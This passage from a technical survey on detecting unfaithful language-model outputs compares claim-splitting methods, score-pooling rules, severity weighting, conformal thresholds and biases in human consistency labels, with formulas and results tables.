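Real prompts differ more than this example suggests. Magomere and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two prompts for splitting single sentences from PerplexityAI's answers. FActScore's prompt produced 10.8 claims per sentence, while the prompt from VeriScore, a method that extracts only verifiable claims, produced 2.5. The choice of model also affects the count. Using the same prompt, Yang and colleagues got an average of 7.8 facts per summary from one version of GPT-3.5 and 13.0 from another, compared with 8.7 written by people. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found closer agreement between ChatGPT and human annotators. Both wrote the same number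 of claims for 211 of 277 sentences, while ChatGPT wrote more for 48 and fewer for 18.

Supported fractions are therefore comparable only if the same model and prompt did the splitting.

Magomere and colleagues also measured how well different ways of splitting worked when a specialised checker judged the claims. These are averages over six sets of sentences, passages and whole answers:

| Splitting method | Claims per input | Balanced accuracy |
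|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| VeriScore prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Their own trained version of Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| DyDecomp, which learns when to split | 1.7 | 64.7% |

The methods that produced the most and the fewest claims did worse than the middle of the range, but the methods also differ in other ways. The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same model. Their gap was largest on multi-sentence passages from ChatGPT, where FActScore's prompt produced 17.6 claims and a balanced accuracy of 61.6%, while VeriScore's produced 5.8 claims and 73.7%. A passage counted as supported only if all its claims were supported, so more claims meant more chances for a false alarm, which probably explains part of the gap.

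### Does splitting into claims improve accuracy?

In 2022, Glover and colleagues found no benefit from units smaller than a sentence. They used rules instead of a language model to split summary sentences into short statements of who did what, then scored these against source sentences with an NLI model. On the SummaC benchmark, balanced accuracy fell from 75.1% with whole sentences to 71.4% with the smaller units. With two other NLI models, it fell by 2.7 and 1.3 points.

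The way they pooled the scores may partly explain why smaller units did not help. They averaged the scores within each sentence and then averaged the sentences, so one low score among several units had little effect. The result doesn't show how smaller units would have done under a stricter rule.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) found that weaker language-model judges gain more from splitting because the smaller claims are simpler, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 paper also identified ways splitting adds noise, such as breaking a text into too many fragments or losing context. In its tests on long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing, at 50.2% with FActScore's prompt, which produced 73 claims per answer, and 52.2% with VeriScore's, which produced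 28.

Lu and colleagues asked whether each judge has a preferred claim size. They measure size as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts in the claim})$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four facts has atomicity 2. They built claims of different sizes by merging human-written facts, then measured each judge's confidence, the gap between its probabilities for "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, an older Llama model about pairs, and a small T5 model about groups of four. The smallest possible claim was evidently not the best for every judge.

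DyDecomp is a small model trained to decide whether to split a claim further. Its reward is the change in the judge's confidence, since the new claims have no human labels. Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy across the tests (0.88). Compared with fixed prompts, DyDecomp raised confidence by 0.07 on average, and it raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on claims from PerplexityAI with two or four facts.

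The accuracy gain did not carry over to ChatGPT's claims. For claims with four facts, DyDecomp had the highest accuracy of the five splitting methods in all three set-ups on PerplexityAI's claims, but the lowest in all three on ChatGPT's. Six of the other methods' twelve results on the ChatGPT claims were exactly 83.5%, and five of twelve on the PerplexityAI claims were exactly 39.2%. This repetition suggests that in those cases the methods gave every claim the same verdict, most likely "false", since one rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim. That could explain DyDecomp's opposite results, because a method that splits less would reject fewer claims, which raises accuracy where most claims are true and lowers it where most are false.

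The later results of Magomere and colleagues fit this explanation. On the Copilot answers, DyDecomp produced fewer than two claims per answer. It accepted 93.7% of the supported answers but caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones.

### Evidence and labels for each claim

Splitting the output may not help if the judge still has to search the whole source for each claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news events. They split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators labelled each one and marked the passages in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false, given different combinations of labels and evidence. They scored its verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores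 for "true" and "false".

| Labels given for the sub-claims | Evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No sub-claims | All the evidence, once | 56.4% |
| Human labels | All the evidence, repeated for each sub-claim | 58.7% |
| Human labels | Marked passages for each sub-claim | 62.7% |
| None | All the evidence, repeated | 58.1% |
| None | Marked passages | 54.9% |
| Qwen3's own labels | All the evidence, repeated | 43.4% |
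| Qwen3's own labels | Marked passages | 59.6% |

Only human labels combined with marked passages gave a statistically significant gain over the unsplit claim. That set-up tells the model which parts of the rumour are true, so its result is an upper limit that no automatic method can count on reaching. Even with this help, the gain was only about six points. Marked passages without labels did worse than no splitting, and Qwen3's own labels with repeated evidence did much worse.

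On two other datasets, which had neither human labels nor marked passages for the sub-claims, splitting claims lowered macro-F1 from 75.5% to 68.8% on one and from 73.7% to 72.5% on the other. The second drop could be due to chance.

These tests differ from summary checking because the language model judged whether a rumour was true, and it did so freely instead of applying the conjunctive rule to the sub-claim labels. The results show that a list of sub-claims can distract a model when it comes with unreliable verdicts and a large block of undifferentiated evidence, but they do not show that the rule itself fails.

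### When the judge is strong enough

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, presents the main case against splitting text into claims. On that benchmark, splitting left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged, helped some specialised checkers and hurt others, and made checking two to four times as expensive.

The paper's own checker is an alternative that aims to do within the model what claim methods do by splitting the text. The paper uses GPT-4 to create realistic factual errors, then trains small models to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several source sentences. The best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

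The finding has held up well for short texts, since the decision models that judge each text without splitting it do about as well on LLM-AggreFact as GauntletScore, which splits some texts. Splitting costs two to four times as much, which suggests that most texts in the benchmark contain only a few claims, so a strong judge has little to overlook.

Splitting an output into claims has more room to help when the output is long. GauntletScore's better detection of errors in multi-sentence news summaries is one sign of this, although splitting was not its only advantage. RT4CHART's five-point gain over a single prompt is another, but it was measured with GPT-4o mini, which is far from the strongest judge now available. A better test would give a current frontier model the same long outputs, once whole and once split into claims, with nothing else changed.

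## Scoring rules between the average and the minimum

One error barely changes the mean score of a long output, but a single misjudged unit can determine the minimum. Several other rules penalise a single low score more than the mean does without depending on that score alone. They work the same way whether the units are arcs, sentences or claims.

### The product

The simplest of these rules multiplies the unit scores:

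$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

This equals the probability that the output is consistent under the conjunctive rule if the units are independent of each other and the scores are calibrated, meaning that the source supports 90% of the units that score 0.90.

The product shrinks quickly as outputs get longer. If every unit scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for 5 units, 0.60 for 10 and 0.36 for 20. With calibrated scores that is correct, because 20 such units probably include an error. But if the source supports 99% of the units that score 0.95, the true probability for 20 units is 0.82, so a calibration error of 0.04 per unit produces an error of 0.46 in the product.

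Without independence, calibrated scores only put limits on the probability that every unit is supported:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all supported}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

If 20 units each have a calibrated score of 0.95, the probability that all of them are consistent is between 0 and 0.95. The minimum score equals the upper limit, so it is the most optimistic estimate that calibrated scores allow, even though taking the minimum is usually considered a strict rule.

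Calibration varies widely between judges. *HalluScan* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.368 between an entailment model's scores and the observed rates, with 74% of the scores between 0.9 and 1.0 whatever the true label. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a gap of only 0.05 for another judge, AlignScore, with over 40% of its scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying scores is reasonable with AlignScore but not with the entailment model in *HalluScan*.

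### The geometric mean and softer minimums

The geometric mean takes the *n*th root of the product, which removes the penalty for length:

$$\text{score} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

It no longer estimates a probability, but a correct output whose units all score 0.95 now scores 0.95 at any length. It belongs to a family called power means, which have an adjustable parameter *r*:

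$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Setting *r* = 1 gives the ordinary mean, and *r* = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0, and the minimum as *r* falls towards minus infinity.

A soft minimum also has an adjustable parameter, the temperature γ:

$$\text{score} = -\gamma \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-p_i/\gamma}\right)$$

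A low temperature brings the score close to the minimum and a high one brings it close to the mean. Many versions leave out the 1/*n*, and their score can fall below the true minimum by as much as γ log *n*. This follows from the bounds that *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives for the corresponding soft maximum, with the signs reversed. With γ = 0.1 and no 1/*n*, a correct output whose units all score 0.95 would get 0.79 with 5 units and 0.65 with 20. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) includes the 1/*n* to correct for this.

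The lowest-*k* rule averages only the *k* lowest scores. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as *p*<sub>(1)</sub>, *p*<sub>(2)</sub> and so on, it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{(1)} + \cdots + p_{(k)}}{k}$$

Here are the results for the three invented ten-arc outputs, where A contains an error, B is correct but reworded, and C is correct but has one badly misjudged arc:

| Rule | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
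|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.805 | 0.858 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Soft minimum, γ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.49 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Every rule except the mean ranks B above A. None of the rules ranks C above A, as expected of symmetric rules. The lowest-*k* rule orders A and B correctly up to *k* = 4 and incorrectly from *k* = 5.

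The rules differ more in how they handle length. This table shows the score of an output with one wrong arc at 0.05 and the rest at 0.95:

| Number of arcs | Mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Soft minimum, γ = 0.1 | Two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.905 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

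The geometric and harmonic means still dilute the error, but more slowly. The lowest-*k* rule doesn't dilute it if *k* is fixed, but longer outputs are then more likely to have a false alarm among their *k* lowest scores. If *k* is a fixed share of the units, such as the lowest tenth, the rule dilutes the error too.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to differences between scores near zero. Lowering the wrong arc in output A from 0.05 to 0.0005 takes the geometric mean from 0.71 to 0.45, a bigger drop than the original error caused. Few judges are accurate enough for the difference between those two arc scores to be meaningful. A floor, such as counting every score below 0.01 as 0.01, limits this effect.

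*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) measures how confident a language model was in each word it wrote, averages the scores of neighbouring words in pairs, and takes the lowest average. Using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average within pairs lowered ROC-AUC by about 20 points on 899 answers from RAGTruth. When one word scores near zero, the ordinary average keeps half of its neighbour's score, while the geometric mean loses nearly all of it. These scores measure the model's confidence, not support from a source, but any judge that sometimes scores correct units near zero would cause the same problem.

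### Evidence for the intermediate rules

Few studies compare these rules directly. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) used over 100 questions about a company's staff handbook, each with a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer. Two small language models scored each sentence. For separating correct from partly correct answers, combining the sentence scores with the harmonic mean gave the highest F1 (0.81). Taking the minimum gave the lowest (0.66), which was no better than accepting every answer (0.67).

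The harmonic mean's lead is somewhat uncertain. Cheung chose the threshold with the best F1 for each rule, apparently on the same answers used to compare the rules. Cheung also rescaled the sentence scores, which made some of them negative. The harmonic mean needs positive scores, so the method adjusted any that weren't positive, which may have in effect set a minimum score.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares pooling rules on long answers written without a source. The ordinary mean did best overall. The geometric mean and a rank-weighted average were competitive, but beat it in only about a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Taking the minimum lowered the correlation with the reference grades by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. However, the test favoured the mean because each reference grade was also a mean, the share of an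 answer's units that were correct.

### Counting low scores

A count rule ignores how low a score is and only counts the units below a threshold *t*:

$$K = \text{number of units with } p_i < t$$

The method rejects the output if *K* is at least *k*. With *k* = 1, this is the any-unit rule. *JointCQ* (2025) applies this rule twice, counting a sentence as wrong if any of its claims is wrong, and a response as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong.

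Count rules don't need calibrated scores, only a threshold that separates supported units from unsupported ones reasonably well. Requiring two low scores prevents a single false alarm from rejecting an output, but it also lets a single detected error through. As before, let *a* be the chance that a supported unit falls below the threshold and *d* the chance that the wrong one does. If the units are independent and the inconsistent outputs have exactly one wrong unit, balanced accuracy is

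$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d-a}{2}\binom{n-1}{k-1}a^{k-1}(1-a)^{n-k}$$

The last three factors give the probability that exactly *k* − 1 of the other units are false alarms, because only then does the remaining unit decide the verdict. With *a* = 5% and *d* = 80%, the results are:

| Number of units | At least one low score | At least two low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.5% | 56.4% |
| 10 | 73.6% | 61.2% |
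| 20 | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 62.9% |

Requiring two low scores instead of one helps only when there are more than 20 units, and then only slightly. It helps much more when one error affects several units, as a wrong verb does with arcs. If the error makes three of 20 arcs wrong, and the judge catches each independently, requiring two low scores gives a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 68% for requiring one. But a misread synonym can also lower the scores of several correct arcs at once, which reduces this advantage.

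Dividing the count of units below the threshold by *n* gives their share, which brings back dilution. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) instead uses the share of cited claims that score at least 0.5. Its main comparison held for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, but the shares changed. A second judge found almost the same share of supported claims (52.1% against 51.2%), although the two judges agreed on only 74.9% of individual claims. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a share over thousands of claims, but they would not in a verdict that depends on one claim.

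### HallDetect: a geometric mean with a cut-off

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, combine a geometric mean with an any-claim rule. In their system, HallDetect, a small language model copies out up to ten claims from the output. The system divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping passages of different lengths. An NLI model compares each claim *c* with each passage *k*, and the claim's score is its best support minus its best contradiction:

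$$s(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

The two maxima can come from different passages. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a geometric mean needs positive numbers, so HallDetect has two rules:

- If any claim scores zero or less, it flags the output.
- Otherwise, it flags the output if the geometric mean of the claim scores is 0.5 or lower.

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested the system with three language models for extracting claims. The table gives the range over the three, with precision and recall for inconsistent outputs:

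| Benchmark | Kind of output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM | News summaries | 58.0–64.3% | 96.1–100% | 73.4–77.1% |
| TofuEval | Dialogue summaries | 20.9–22.4% | 81.8–94.7% | 33.3–36.2% |
| FalseSum | Summaries with deliberate errors | 53.3–62.3% | 86.4–95.2% | 67.8–73.1% |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical answers | 30.5–51.2% | 89.3–98.0% | 45.5–67.2% |

HallDetect misses few errors, but on TofuEval it raises between three and four false alarms for every inconsistent summary it catches. Oukelmoun and colleagues accept this because they designed the system for auditing, where they consider a missed error worse than a false alarm. This trade-off is reasonable if someone checks the flagged claims, but less so if the system rejects outputs automatically.

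When the same NLI model judged each whole news summary against the whole article, it had a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 51.7%. The study didn't separately test splitting the output, using shorter passages and the pooling rule, so the gain in recall could come from any of them. It also used only one threshold and reports no ROC-AUC, so it doesn't show whether HallDetect ranks outputs better or just flags more of them.

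The result can jump when a claim's score crosses zero. Suppose nine of an output's ten claims score 0.89. If the tenth scores 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.57 and HallDetect accepts the output, but if it scores −0.01, HallDetect flags the output with the highest possible hallucination score.

This jump particularly affects claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Both probabilities are low for such a claim, so its score is close to zero and small fluctuations can change its sign. In an illustrative example from the paper, a summary includes the claim that new stations will have underground parking, which the source never mentions. The highest support probability is 0.06 and the highest contradiction probability is 0.21, so the score is −0.15 and the system flags the summary. The paper describes the cut-off as a penalty for a confident contradiction, but here a weak contradiction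 triggered it. Flagging the summary is correct under the strict definition of consistency, but if the highest contradiction probability had been 0.05, the score would have been 0.01 and the same invented detail would have avoided the cut-off.

Correct claims can also fall below zero. A claim with a support score of 0.90 from one passage fails if any other passage gets a contradiction score of 0.90 or more. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns as the main cause of these false contradictions, because dividing the text separates a "he" from the name it refers to.

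### Weighting errors by severity

All the rules so far treat units alike, so a wrong drug dose counts as much as a wrong publication year. *VetScore*, the method for checking answers to veterinary questions, gives each claim a harm rating *w* from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating describes how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. With *v* = 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, the score is

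$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}\,(1-v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}}$$

The exponent *p* is 2.426, which turns the five ratings into weights of about 1, 5.4, 14.4, 28.9 and 49.6. The researchers chose this value so that claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common.

The earlier medical note can be split into three claims: the patient's tumour is benign, the patient drove to the clinic, and the visit was on Monday. If the first has a harm rating of 5 and the others have 1, an output that calls the tumour malignant scores 0.04 and one that says the patient walked scores 0.98. With equal weights, both would score 0.67. With DAE's mean, the output with the tumour error scored higher than the other.

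The weighted score is still an average rather than a conjunctive rule, so supported claims with high harm ratings can dilute an error. The harm rating applies to the claim, not the size of the error, so a dose wrong by 1% gets the same weight as one wrong by a factor of ten. A user who wants a strict rule only for dangerous claims can reject any output with an unsupported claim rated 4 or 5.

Harm is hard to rate consistently. Veterinary students and practitioners had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for harm, compared with 0.62 for whether the source supported a claim. The researchers also tested an absolute score, which adds up the weights of the unsupported claims without dividing by the total. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the correlations with scores from human ratings were:

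| Score | With harm weights | Support only |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.740 | 0.666 |
| Normalised for each passage | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| Normalised for each answer | 0.772 | 0.788 |

The model's harm ratings helped only with the absolute score. For the score divided by the total weight, checking support alone worked slightly better. The human scores came from applying the same formula to the experts' ratings, and nobody rated how serious a passage's errors were overall, so the correlations don't show whether vets would agree with the formula.

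### Learning the pooling rule from labels

A developer can learn a scoring rule from labelled outputs instead of choosing one by hand. A soft minimum makes this easy because its temperature can be a trainable parameter. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* demonstrates this for the corresponding soft maximum. Training then finds the point between the minimum and the mean that best fits the labels.

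*INSIGHT* (2025), a system that predicts when a robot needs help, learns a score for each step from one label per attempt and pools the scores with a soft maximum. It does not learn the temperature from the data but fixes it at a value that keeps the soft maximum close to the true maximum, on the assumption that a failed attempt contains at least one step that should have triggered a call for help.

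The pooling rule also affects how a model learns to score each unit. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to state its confidence in each claim when only the final result has a label. Suppose a wrong answer has ten steps, each with a confidence of 80%. Their product is 11%, which is suitably low for the whole answer, so training does little to correct the ten overconfident scores. With the minimum, at least one step's confidence must drop to 11% to give the same result, which encourages the model to identify the weakest step.

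Jia and colleagues use a soft rule, a weighted average in which a unit's weight grows exponentially with its error score. Their analysis implies that raising one unit's error score can lower the pooled score. For example, with 20 units and a temperature of 0.2, one error score of 0.95 and nineteen of 0 give a pooled score of 0.82. If the nineteen rise to 0.5, the pooled score falls to 0.65, even though the output looks worse. The other formulas in this section don't have this problem.

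A learned rule can be no stricter than the labels it is trained on. If annotators mark every output with an error as inconsistent, training should favour a rule close to the minimum, as far as noise in the unit scores allows. If they overlook small errors in mostly correct outputs, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, the rule will learn to overlook them too. Testing on more labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem.

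### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It does not assume that scores are calibrated or that units are independent. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to delete doubtful claims from an output so that everything left is correct with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

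The procedure needs *m* outputs in which people have labelled every claim. For each output, it finds the highest score given to an unsupported claim, which is the lowest threshold that would remove all the errors. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. In a new output, it keeps only the claims that score above this threshold.

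Suppose α = 20% and the values for nine labelled outputs are 0, 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.81, where 0 means no errors. The threshold is the eighth value, 0.62. If the new output is of the same kind as the nine, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten values are sorted. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth value, in which case the threshold removes every error.

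Since each value covers a whole output, the guarantee includes the effects of length and of errors that occur together. It still depends on several conditions:

- The labelled outputs and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of questions, models and splitting methods.
- The labels must be right, or the guarantee applies only to the annotators' idea of support.
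- Joining the remaining claims back into a text must not add or remove anything.
- The probability is an average over new outputs and over possible sets of labelled examples.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims in 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three tasks. For short biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of outputs without errors from about 25% to 80%. For general questions and mathematics problems, removing about a quarter and a tenth of the claims respectively raised it by about 15 points. They checked whether claims were true, not whether a given source supported them, but the procedure works with any definition of support.

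The averaging in the last condition can hide poor results on some subjects. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that filtered outputs were correct much less often for subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data. They also learned a better way to combine claim scores, which raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at a 90% guarantee on medical questions. Another version varies the guarantee so that most answers keep at least 70% of their claims. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 63% guarantee kept almost the whole answer, while a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly all of it.

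Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the exchangeability condition fails. They gave the models reference texts and set thresholds with claims written by GPT-4. On answers from a different model, the share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, especially for mathematics. That share also dropped sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples restored the target rate but left many more outputs empty. An empty output counts as error-free, so a method can meet its guarantee by deleting every claim.

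Deleting claims also differs from deciding whether to accept an output as it stands. With α = 10%, at most 10% of all outputs keep every claim and still contain an error. But if only 20% of outputs keep every claim, up to half of those could contain an error.

For a yes-or-no verdict, *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) instead limits the share of inconsistent outputs that a detector misses. One of its scores is the lowest sentence score, but the approach works with any pooling rule, since it only needs a threshold that catches enough of the known inconsistent outputs. The pooling rule then determines the number of false alarms. A threshold on the mean that rejects output A also rejects B and C, while a threshold on the geometric mean can reject A and C but accept B.

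## Whether human labels follow the rule that any error counts

Comparisons of pooling rules, learned rules and conformal thresholds all depend on human labels, and all assume that a person who labels a summary "consistent" has found no errors in it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators often accept a summary when most of it is right, a tendency they call averaging bias. Checking every statement in a long summary is tiring, so a reader may fall back on an overall impression. If one sentence in three is wrong, the minimum of the true sentence labels is 0 and the mean is 0.67, and an annotator going by overall impression may well call the summary consistent.

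### How the test works

Because the benchmarks they used label each summary as a whole and not its individual sentences, they split each summary into sentences and had five open-weight language models judge each sentence against the source, answering 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. They then computed the Pearson correlation of the summary's label with the minimum of these answers and with their mean.

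| Benchmark | Items | Sentences per item | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | Summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | Mostly statements from generated answers |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | Summaries of reports, papers, news and meetings |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | CNN/DailyMail summaries, half with deliberate errors |

If the labels follow the rule that any error counts, and the judges rarely make mistakes, the labels should correlate better with the minimum unit score than with the mean. If they correlate at least as well with the mean, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the labels do not follow the rule.

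Their proof uses a simple model. A summary has *M* sentences, and each is faithful with probability *p*, independently of the others. The judge gets each sentence wrong with probability ε, again independently, and errs equally often on faithful and unfaithful sentences. With a perfect judge (ε = 0), the minimum is identical to a label that follows the rule, so their correlation is 1. The correlation of the mean with the same label is

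$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{M\,p^{M-1}}{1+p+p^2+\cdots+p^{M-1}}}$$

For three sentences that are each faithful with probability 0.8, this gives a correlation of √(3 × 0.64 / 2.44) ≈ 0.89. The correlation is below 1 because the mean varies among summaries with one, two and three errors, while the label is the same for all of them.

Judge errors reduce both correlations, but they reduce the minimum's faster. These are the values for the same three-sentence summaries, with labels that follow the rule perfectly:

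| Judge's error rate per sentence | Correlation with the minimum | Correlation with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

When the judge's error rate is above about 15%, the mean performs better than the minimum even though the annotators applied the rule correctly. The test is therefore valid only for judges with error rates below a threshold, which depends on *p* and on the lengths of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues calculate thresholds of 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. Under their model, the minimum should perform better on DiverSumm and HaluEval with any judge that errs less than half the time.

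### What the correlations show

Each cell gives the correlation with the minimum first and the mean second.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
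| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean gives the highest correlation for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. For Qwen3-8B on AggreFact-CNN, the minimum's correlation is very slightly higher than the mean's. Each correlation is uncertain by 0.06 to 0.10 on the three smaller benchmarks, so many of the differences there could be due to chance. On HaluEval the uncertainty is only about 0.01.

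Zhang and colleagues argue that labels can be heavily biased even when the mean and the minimum correlate with them about equally well. They simulated annotators who accept a summary if at least half of its sentences are faithful, and mixed their labels with strict ones. With a perfect judge and 60% lenient labels, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher than the minimum's on AggreFact-CNN. On DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal with 40% lenient labels. A slightly higher correlation for the minimum therefore does not show that the labels are strict, and the size of the gap is a poor measure of how many are lenient.

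### Errors in summaries labelled consistent

Zhang and colleagues got more direct evidence by checking the labels. They selected summaries labeled "consistent" that contained at least one sentence flagged by all five judges. One of the researchers then reviewed up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, rating only those sentences.

| Benchmark | Share of "consistent" summaries flagged by all five | Sentences reviewed | Confirmed as errors |
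|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 (89%) |

Some of these are clear annotator mistakes. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said their manager was six games from winning the title. But three of the four DiverSumm examples the study prints are leftover text, such as a notice that a report will be updated. An annotator looking for false statements could reasonably ignore these.

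The review form hid the judges' verdicts, but the reviewer could infer them because only flagged sentences needed a rating. The review also excluded summaries that the judges had accepted, so it cannot measure how many errors the labels miss overall.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) suggests that a more thorough search finds more errors. The researchers had a language model propose as many candidate errors as possible in summaries from the existing DeFacto dataset, then checked the candidates by hand. They found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had labelled consistent.

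However, an annotator can miss errors without averaging. Suppose an annotator applies the conjunctive rule but overlooks half of all wrong sentences at random. For the three-sentence summaries in the model, the annotator's labels would then have a correlation of 0.63 with the mean of a perfect judge's answers and 0.62 with the minimum, even though the annotator never weighed good sentences against bad ones. Summary length could help distinguish the two explanations. An averaging annotator is more likely to accept a summary with one error in fifteen sentences than one with one error in three, while an annotator who overlooks errors at random is equally likely to miss the error in both. The study does not test for this difference.

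### The same test inside sentences

The comparison of atomic claims within sentences was the same test, but with labels for sentences instead of summaries. The mean won all ten times, by 0.11 to 0.16 on TofuEval and by 0.03 to 0.10 on MSumBench.

All five judges flagged the same claim as unsupported in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people labelled faithful, and in 9.8% of those in MSumBench. The researchers reviewed ten of these flagged sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. One sentence gave a resolution the wrong number, and another called a vote unanimous when the source showed only that a majority was in favour. If these small samples are typical, about 5% of the sentences labelled faithful contain an error that all five judges can find.

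The low confirmation rates also raise doubts about the correlations, because even a unanimous verdict was wrong about half the time in these samples. The study gives no error rate or threshold for claims, but under its model, if a sentence has five claims and 95% of all claims are supported, the test requires judges to err on fewer than about 4.5% of claims. The lowest error rate the study measured for any judge on sentences was 10%. The ten wins for the mean could therefore easily come from judge errors.

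### How accurate the judges are

To estimate the error rates for sentences, one annotator labelled every sentence in 25 random summaries from each benchmark. The estimates ranged from 10% to 29%, all below the relevant thresholds. Some of the 95% confidence intervals extend above the thresholds, although Zhang and colleagues state that none do. In their table, the upper bounds on AggreFact-CNN are between 22% and 26% for the five judges, all above the threshold of 17.5%. On AggreFact-Other, the upper bounds for three of the five judges are above the threshold.

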